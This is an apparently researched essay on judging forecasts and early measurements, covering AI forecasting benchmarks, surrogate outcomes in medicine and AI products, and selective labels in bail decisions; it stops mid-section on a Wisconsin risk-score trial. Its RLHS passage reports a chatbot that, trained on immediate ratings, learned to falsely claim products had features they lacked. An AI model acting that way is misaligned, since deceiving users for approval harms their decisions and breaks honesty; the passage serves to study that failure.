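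The main ForecastBench ranking does not measure how well a system forecasts without a market price. Accuracy without a price is the relevant evidence for claims that have no market, such as whether a particular defendant would reoffend or whether one laboratory's hypothesis is correct. If a question already has a market, a user may not care whether the AI's accuracy comes from the price.

ForecastBench's published scores are also hard to compare over time. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. ForecastBench rescales the index to the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average had risen.

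The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the old human baseline. No results from it had appeared by early December.

### People and AI systems on the same questions

In tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same months, so comparing them does not require the extrapolation from 2024. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

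The cup covered only four months, and its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Points depended on how close a forecast was and for how long, which rewards frequent updating, and software can do that with far less effort than a person. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

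Metaculus also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives no real evidence that either team was better. The professionals had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

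The Metaculus results are better evidence of near-parity over a few months than ForecastBench's, because both teams worked under current conditions. In July, Good Judgment based one of its arguments on Metaculus's statement that professionals had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but the results show that this was no longer true of the 2026 seasons.

### How many questions a comparison needs

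Whether a live test can detect a difference between two forecasters depends on how much their scores vary from question to question. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, measured this in a backtest. Two versions of Google's Gemini received the same research summaries on 1,417 questions from October 2025, all of which resolved by December. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.129 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had a score of 0.138, a gap of 0.009 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.016).

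A live test involves the same arithmetic. Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores, and $n$ the number of questions. The 95% interval extends on each side of the measured gap by about

$$\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For the two Gemini models this margin was 0.007, so $s$ was about 0.134. With 57 questions and the same $s$, the margin would be 0.035, about as large as the gap between the best and the worst of the four leading models that Liptay and colleagues compared as research agents. Reducing the margin to 0.009 would take about 860 questions, and a test of that size would detect a true gap of 0.009 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,750 questions.

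Comparing forecasters takes fewer questions when their forecasts are similar, because their scores differ less on each question. The superforecasters often stayed close to the market price, so their margin against the market was about 0.017 on only 57 questions. But the formula assumes the questions are independent, so a test with many questions about the same election or war needs more questions than the formula gives.

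A developer can collect 1,750 outcomes within months if the questions resolve in weeks. The same comparison for twenty-year forecasts would take at least twenty years, and the systems being compared would be long obsolete by then.

### From weeks to decades

Short-term records would still be useful if forecasters who are good over weeks were also good over decades. There is some evidence of this for forecasts within a year. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the newspaper that he thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long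 enough to test this rigorously.

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from human forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions that experts and well-educated generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, the forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success.

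On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 across the three horizons, against 0.057 for the others. They also beat a formula that gave every country the actual frequency of change for that period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors grew by about 0.005 for each year added to the horizon on borders, and by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons.

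So long-range forecasting can work, and accuracy declined more slowly on the subject where expertise helped. If this pattern held generally, people could check whether specialists in a field beat generalists over five years before trusting them over twenty-five. But two subjects are too few to establish that.

The study was also small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. They made their judgments quickly, on a scale with steps of 0.1, and 65% of their answers were zero. Of the countries on the nuclear list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea went on to declare themselves nuclear powers. The specialists' advantage therefore depends heavily on a few cases, even though the researchers scored more than a thousand forecasts.

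The forecasts of nuclear war show how much a ranking can depend on one event. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to the use of nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. None were used, and the specialists had the better Brier score over the 10- and 25-year horizons together, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73, if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record does not help in choosing between their answers.

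The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts with horizons of at least ten years and found it hard to learn much from them, even though many of their outcomes are already known. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the actual figure disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people only from age 15.

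Few of these forecasters gave probabilities, so a reviewer cannot tell whether a failed prediction was a confident mistake or a cautious guess. Most of the forecasts also lacked a simple baseline to show how hard the questions were. These omissions cannot be fixed afterwards, so a ten-year forecast made now will be useful as evidence only if the forecaster includes a probability, exact rules for deciding the answer, and a baseline such as the current trend from the outset.

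### Does near-term accuracy favour any view of long-term risk?

Forecasters disagree widely about the chance of a global catastrophe this century, and it would help to know which to trust. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They tried to persuade each other and answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics over short, medium and long horizons.

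By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

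The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant. On this evidence, choosing the forecasters with the best three-year record would not raise or lower the estimate of long-term risk.

This does not prove that short-term skill is irrelevant. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's accuracy score, and that noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. For example, if a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to differ significantly from zero, so a weak relationship could have been missed, though a strong one should still have been visible. Even a clear correlation would only have shown what accurate short-term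 forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

### When good forecasters make the same mistake

The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress. They gave low probabilities to the results that AI systems later reached on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

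| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Expecting faster technological progress in general would therefore have improved their AI forecasts but made their hydrogen forecasts worse.

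Averaging cannot remove a mistake that most forecasters share, and adding AI forecasters may not help much if they share it too. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Alpöge released the proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

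Some of the experts Alexander spoke to see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. They argue that an event with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty, and that the many misses between 2022 and 2026 amount to one large miss because all AI capabilities tend to advance together.

The tournament's figures allow a rough check of this reply. If the four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that all four would happen with a probability of

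$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 32,000. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the probability of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The reply therefore makes the superforecasters' record look much less bad, but it still leaves them with a serious miss. For the subject experts, the same calculation gives between 1 in 500 and about 1 in 12, so their record might just be bad luck.

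The reply is weaker for mistakes that forecasters repeat. Everyone who forecast in summer 2026 could see that earlier forecasts had been too low and could adjust. If they still underestimated the next year's progress, that is at least partly new evidence against their methods. One possible cause is that forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when progress speeds up. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Alexander that instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid AI progress does not solve the problem, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

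Correlation also limits how much credit forecasters can earn. If each pair of $n$ errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average carries about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred questions about AI progress are worth about two. Anyone who excuses a hundred misses as a single piece of bad luck would have to treat a hundred successes on similar questions as a single piece of good luck.

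### Training on events that have resolved

Developers now use resolved events to train forecasting models as well as to test them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes-or-no questions from news articles published before a chosen date. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reasoned about each question using only earlier articles and gave a probability. Another language model, which did not see the forecast, then read later news to decide what had happened.

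The reward was $\log p$ if the event happened and $\log(1-p)$ if it did not, where $p$ was the forecast probability. As with the Brier score, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability it believes, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The model made four attempts at each question, and training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring attempts more likely, without anyone having to judge that reasoning.

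After the model was trained on 5,120 questions, its Brier score on 293 later questions from Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The model's calibration error fell by about half. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

All the training questions had horizons of a few days to several weeks, and the method makes longer ones hard to include. As in a backtest, every event has to resolve after the model's training cutoff. If forecasting training begins a year after the cutoff, no outcome can be more than a year past the cutoff, so training on ten-year forecasts would require a model with a ten-year-old cutoff.

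Rewarding a model for its answers to short-term questions may also teach it habits that fail over longer periods. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month. A model that answers "almost certainly not" to every one-month question will score very well. But the event has a 91% chance of happening at least once in twenty years, and a model that has learned only that things rarely change could be confidently wrong about that longer period.

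## Early measurements used in place of late outcomes

A forecaster's record on questions that resolve within weeks is weak evidence about their forecasts for decades ahead, because the questions concern different events. A surrogate outcome, or surrogate, is an early measurement connected to the late outcome itself, as tumour shrinkage is to survival. Similarly, a company testing an AI tutor can check, long before the final exam, which students finish the first unit.

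A surrogate is usually easy to measure. It is much harder to know whether improving it will improve the late outcome.

### Why correlation is not enough

Patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer than other patients, but a drug that shrinks tumours doesn't necessarily lengthen lives. Fitter patients might respond better to the drug and also live longer whatever they take, or the drug might shrink the tumour while damaging the heart.

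In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules out both problems. Once we know a person's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the person received must tell us nothing more about the late outcome. If $A$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome, the condition is

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Researchers usually also account for what they knew about each person beforehand, such as age. Under Prentice's condition, two otherwise similar groups of patients with the same tumour shrinkage have the same survival prospects, even if one group takes a new drug and the other an old one. If the patients on the new drug die sooner, the drug must affect survival in some way that shrinkage does not capture.

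*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two requirements within this condition. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the late outcome. Researchers cannot test either requirement directly because they do not yet have late outcomes from people who received the new treatment.

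### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures all of a treatment's effects, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines many early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Including more early measurements is likely to capture more of the treatment's effect.

The method has three steps, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) summarises. Researchers first take old data that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and use them to learn a prediction rule:

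$$\mu(s, x) = \text{average } Y \text{ among people with } S = s \text{ and } X = x,$$

where $X$ stands for what they knew about each person beforehand. They then run a new experiment, collect only the early measurements, and apply the rule to everyone in both groups. Finally, they subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group. The difference is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

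Suppose the late outcome is passing an exam in two years' time and the early sign is finishing the first unit of a course. In old data, the outcome averaged 0.6 among students who had finished the unit and 0.2 among those who had not. In a new experiment, 50% of the students with the old AI tutor finish the unit, against 60% of those with a new tutor. The average predictions are

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40 \quad \text{(old tutor)},$$

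$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44 \quad \text{(new tutor)}.$$

The index therefore predicts a gain of 0.04, or four more passes per hundred students.

Suppose the new tutor also gives away too many answers, so students practise less. The lost practice lowers every student's chance of passing by 0.05, whether or not the student finishes the unit. The true average with the new tutor is then 0.39, and the true effect is −0.01. The early sign has improved and is correlated with better exam results, but the new tutor makes those results worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A larger experiment would not help, because it would only measure the misleading 0.04 more precisely.

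A hidden common cause can mislead the index even when the treatment has no side effects. Suppose that diligent students finish the unit and also pass the exam, but finishing the unit does not itself help anyone pass. The new tutor makes the unit easier, so another 10% of students finish it, and their chance of passing stays at 0.2. The index again predicts a gain of 0.04, but the true gain is zero. The late data would eventually reveal the problem. With the old tutor, 60% of the finishers pass, but with the new one only

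$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.53$$

of them do, so the choice of tutor still carries information about the outcome after we know who finished.

The index also requires that the old relationship between the early sign and the late outcome still holds. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists this assumption, called comparability, alongside Prentice's condition and a fair comparison between the two groups, which random assignment provides. If the gap in pass rates between finishers and non-finishers has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2 since the old data were collected, the same rise in finishing would raise the pass rate by only 0.02.

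### How well the index has worked for companies

Technology companies run many experiments on their users and can sometimes wait to see whether an early estimate was right. Many use a simpler method than the full index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which gathers lessons from industry, describes the "autosurrogate", in which a company uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure.

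The choice between a raw early measure and a trained index can matter. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates of a treatment's effect from a surrogate index with estimates from customers' actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. But when the researchers used revenue from the first one to six months directly to choose which customers to treat, the results were not detectably better than the company's existing practice.

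*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) covers 200 experiments at Netflix. It compares the decisions Netflix would have made from an index after two weeks with those it would have made from results after two months, if it launched every change with a statistically significant benefit. On average, the index neither overestimated nor underestimated the effects. Of the changes that passed on the index, 79% also passed at two months, and these made up 65% of all the changes that passed at two months. To find as many good changes with the index as with two-month results, Netflix would have to run about 53% more experiments, which is a modest increase when each takes two weeks instead of two months.

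The two-month results are noisy too, so errors in them may explain some of the disagreements. Two months is also a short time. A company that has run hundreds of experiments on the same service has old data that probably resemble the new, but an AI system with a capability its predecessors lacked has no such history, and its users may respond in ways that do not appear in the old data.

### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

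Medicine has the longest record of acting on surrogates. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval pathway for drugs against serious diseases. As ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) explains, the FDA can approve such a drug if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

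In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed cancer drugs granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023, counting each approved use separately because one drug can treat several cancers. Cancer Health reports that 46 of these uses had more than five years of follow-up and that 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 22% of these 46 uses had left the market and 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. That leaves about 29 uses with regular approval, at least nine of which had not shown either benefit.

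The surrogates may have been right in some of the other 57% of cases, since some trials had not finished and others may have been too small to detect a real gain in survival. In many cases the confirming trial measured another surrogate. The FDA moved 48 uses to regular approval in the whole period, 60% of them on the basis of surrogate measures, so even official confirmation often left the late outcome unsettled.

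Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked at a longer period, from 1992 to 2022. Of 166 accelerated approvals, 102 had become regular approvals by August 2024 and 30 had been withdrawn. Only 34 of the 102 had a confirming trial that showed longer survival. Of the confirming trials for the 102, 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

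The original evidence was often weak even as evidence about the surrogate. In 86 of the 102 cases, the main measure was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours responded to the drug. The median trial had 143 patients, and 70 of the trials had no comparison group. Without one, researchers cannot estimate how much the drug improved the surrogate over another treatment, which they need for the last step of a surrogate index.

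Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs that lengthened survival reached regular approval sooner, after a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 years for the rest. A long wait for confirmation is therefore weak evidence that a drug does not lengthen survival.

Acting on a surrogate can still be worthwhile if the successes are large enough. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, who received cancer drugs during the early-access period. Only 45% got a drug for a use that lengthened survival, and 17% got one for a use that later lost its approval. The paper estimates that early access still added about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of roughly $263,000 per year gained. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted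 for 68% of the gain.

These totals come from a model that extends survival curves from trial averages. If they are roughly right, a regulator approving ninety uses can accept many failures for the sake of three great successes. That record is much less reassuring to a patient deciding whether to take one of these drugs, because the surrogate alone does not show whether that drug is among the successes.

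### Breast screening with AI

Few experiments have followed an AI system from an early measurement to a later one. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods.

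Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the early results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, an increase of 29% per woman screened. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and the false-alarm rate was not significantly higher.

The saving in readings is itself a benefit to a hospital short of radiologists. The benefit of finding the extra 76 cancers is harder to judge. Some might otherwise have caused symptoms within months, so finding them early could help a great deal. The next routine screening would have caught others in time anyway. Some would never have caused any harm, and for those women detection leads only to needless treatment, a danger of screening that the UK National Screening Committee stresses.

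Counting interval cancers, which appear between screenings or within two years of the last one, helps to separate these possibilities. If AI finds dangerous tumours that radiologists would have missed, fewer interval cancers should appear later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

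The researchers had set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded, since the whole interval lies below 1.20. The trial did not establish that AI was better, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, which is too strong a claim given the p-value of 0.41. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from an expert panel, describes the reduction as non-significant.

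The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval would mean only about 33 fewer. The figure of 76 is uncertain too, but it seems likely that many of the additional cancers were slow-growing or harmless. Results from the next screening round would help to distinguish these possibilities. If AI found slow-growing cancers sooner, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group. Detecting harmless cancers that would never have shown up would not produce this difference.

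Gommers and colleagues also report that the share of cancers caught by screening, called sensitivity, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The denominator of this share is all the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers raises it as well. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been

$$\frac{338}{338 + 93} \approx 78.4\%.$$

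More than two thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared without a single interval cancer being avoided.

Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and the European panel takes their small size and lack of spread to the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though the researchers report this difference only descriptively. The early and late results are consistent and together support using AI to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers.

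It is not yet known whether AI-supported cancer screening saves lives. The UK National Screening Committee's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) explains that screening aims to reduce deaths from cancer, and that trials large enough to measure this can take many years. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative result, is therefore also a surrogate. It is a better one than the number of cancers detected, but takes longer to measure.

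### Following advice and benefiting from it

People who act on an AI system's advice presumably expect it to help, so a developer might treat their willingness to follow it as an early sign of its value. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured both this willingness and later well-being. The sample was 2,302 people representative of the British population.

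Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Participants filled in well-being questionnaires before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them were still taking part.

At the last session, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. The rate was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. But their well-being was no better than the control group's, with a difference of −0.02 on the study's combined scale (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

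People who followed the advice did improve more than people who did not, by 0.11 on the same scale. But the same gap appeared in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the advice works or that getting more people to follow it would make them happier. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. Readiness to change would then be a hidden common cause, like the students' diligence in the tutor example.

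If the correlation is taken at face value, raising the share of people who follow advice by 16 percentage points would improve average well-being by only about $0.16 \times 0.11 \approx 0.018$. This is well inside the trial's interval, so the trial cannot rule out a benefit of that size. It does show that even when a high share of people follow advice, the benefit can be too small to detect in more than two thousand people.

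Well-being measured right after the conversation was also a poor guide, but it misled in the other direction. People who had discussed a problem felt worse than the control group, by 0.09. Researchers who stopped measuring then would have concluded that AI advice makes people unhappier than small talk does, but the difference disappeared within three weeks.

The choice of comparison also affects what an immediate measurement seems to show. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot felt happier just afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal, but the study measured only momentary happiness. In the British trial, the lift people got from chatting about hobbies had faded almost completely by the second session.

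Early and late measures did agree that personalised advice was better than advice that wasn't personalised. For a randomly chosen half of the people with a personal problem, the chatbot could see details such as their age and their answers to questions about the problem. These people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the last session was 0.05 higher. But the difference in following advice would explain only about a tenth of that gain, even if the correlation between following advice and well-being were entirely causal. Even the personalised advice did no more for well-being than the chat about hobbies.

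Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Three weeks is also early to measure the effects of some kinds of advice. An accountant who decided to retrain as a nurse would barely have applied for a course by then.

### Ratings given before and after the consequences

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how well it will turn out, and the chatbot's claims influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how learning from such ratings affects a chatbot, and whether ratings given later would work better.

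Liang and colleagues built an online shop in which only the chatbot could see the products' features. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask the chatbot which models had it. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings given after a language model had simulated what would follow the customer's decision, such as whether the television met the requirement. They call this second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Language models also played the customers and gave the ratings during training.

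The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy something. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the product. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the person paid, so the best possible score was 1.

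| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the consequences | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost equal immediate ratings, but the one trained on immediate ratings left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, which pleased customers, who only later learned that the claims were false. The immediate ratings therefore did not satisfy Prentice's condition, under which two groups with such similar ratings should have had similar results.

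This failure is worse than the one in the tutor example because the training itself caused it. As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers grew steadily more satisfied but made worse decisions. Ratings collected before training may have been a reasonable guide to good advice, but training rewarded anything that raised them, including deception. Predictions for the new chatbot based on old data about how ratings relate to results would then be badly wrong.

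With the other chatbot, the average rating hardly changed when people learned the consequences, and people who gave higher immediate ratings had generally made better decisions. With the first chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between immediate ratings and the quality of decisions. A developer who had only the immediate ratings could not have told which chatbot's ratings were informative.

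The participants were shopping in an imaginary shop, and the consequences they saw were easy to simulate because the researchers had written them into a product table. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can help even when the simulator makes mistakes, as long as its predictions do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, since the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the ratings can still reward bad advice if the simulator is wrong about what follows from it. For the accountant, a simulated career in nursing would itself be an AI prediction whose outcome nobody had seen.

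## Cases where acting on a claim hides its outcome

When a judge detains a defendant because a system predicts a new offence, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed one if released. Because of this selective labels problem, judges may learn from a later arrest that a release was a mistake, but they cannot learn that a detention was. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* suggests that this imbalance may push decision-makers to be too harsh. Banks likewise never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose for the definitive test. Statisticians call this problem verification bias and have studied it since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

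### How much the hidden outcomes could matter

Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and that 140 of the 700 reoffend. We want to know how many of the 1,000 would have reoffended if judges had released them all. At one extreme, none of the 300 detained defendants would have done so, and at the other, all of them would. The rate therefore lies between

$$\frac{140}{1000} = 14\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{140+300}{1000} = 44\%.$$

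*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) traces bounds of this kind to the economist Charles Manski's 1990 work. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of defendants detained, here 30 percentage points, so collecting more cases would not narrow it.

We can narrow the range by assuming that detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones. Since 20% of released defendants reoffended, the range then shrinks to 20–44%. The assumption fails if judges are bad at recognising risk, which may be what a study is meant to test.

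A stronger assumption gives an exact answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to risk, and that everyone had some chance of release. Researchers can then use released defendants to estimate how similar detained defendants would have behaved. But judges also see things the data omit, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. If they detain people partly for those reasons, a released defendant and a detained one with identical data may pose very different risks.

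### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose the 1,000 defendants went to two judges in this way:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Released | 250 | 450 |
| Reoffended | 35 | 105 |
| Possible rate if all were released | 7–57% | 21–31% |

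Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences. The rate for all defendants must therefore fit both ranges, which leaves 21–31%.

Researchers can also extrapolate to a release rate of 100%. Among the people released, 14% reoffended under the strict judge and about 23% under the lenient one. A straight line through these two points gives about 26% if everyone is released. That implies that about 47% of the people whom even the lenient judge detained would have reoffended, but no data about those people support that figure.

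*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) applies this method to New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released missed a court date or were rearrested. Some judges released 85% or more, so the researchers did not have to extrapolate very far beyond the data. A model corrected for the hidden outcomes had a mean squared error (the average Brier score, for yes-or-no outcomes) about 12.5% lower than one trained only on released defendants. But the researchers estimated the error for detained defendants by the same extrapolation, so the reliability of the improvement depends on the reliability of the extrapolation.

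The comparison also fails if harder cases tend to go to particular judges, or if judges affect defendants in ways other than releasing them, such as ordering regular check-ins. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) describes a subtler problem with using such comparisons to estimate the effects of a decision. When there are many judges with few cases each, every defendant's own case noticeably affects the estimate of the judge's leniency. This brings back some of the bias that random assignment was supposed to remove. The paper's remedy is to leave the defendant's own case out of that estimate.

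### A randomised trial of a risk score

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score improves bail decisions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses factors such as age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation that the judge either require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or accept a signature without a deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge saw the PSA's output at a randomly chosen set of hearings. The judge made the bail decision at every hearing.

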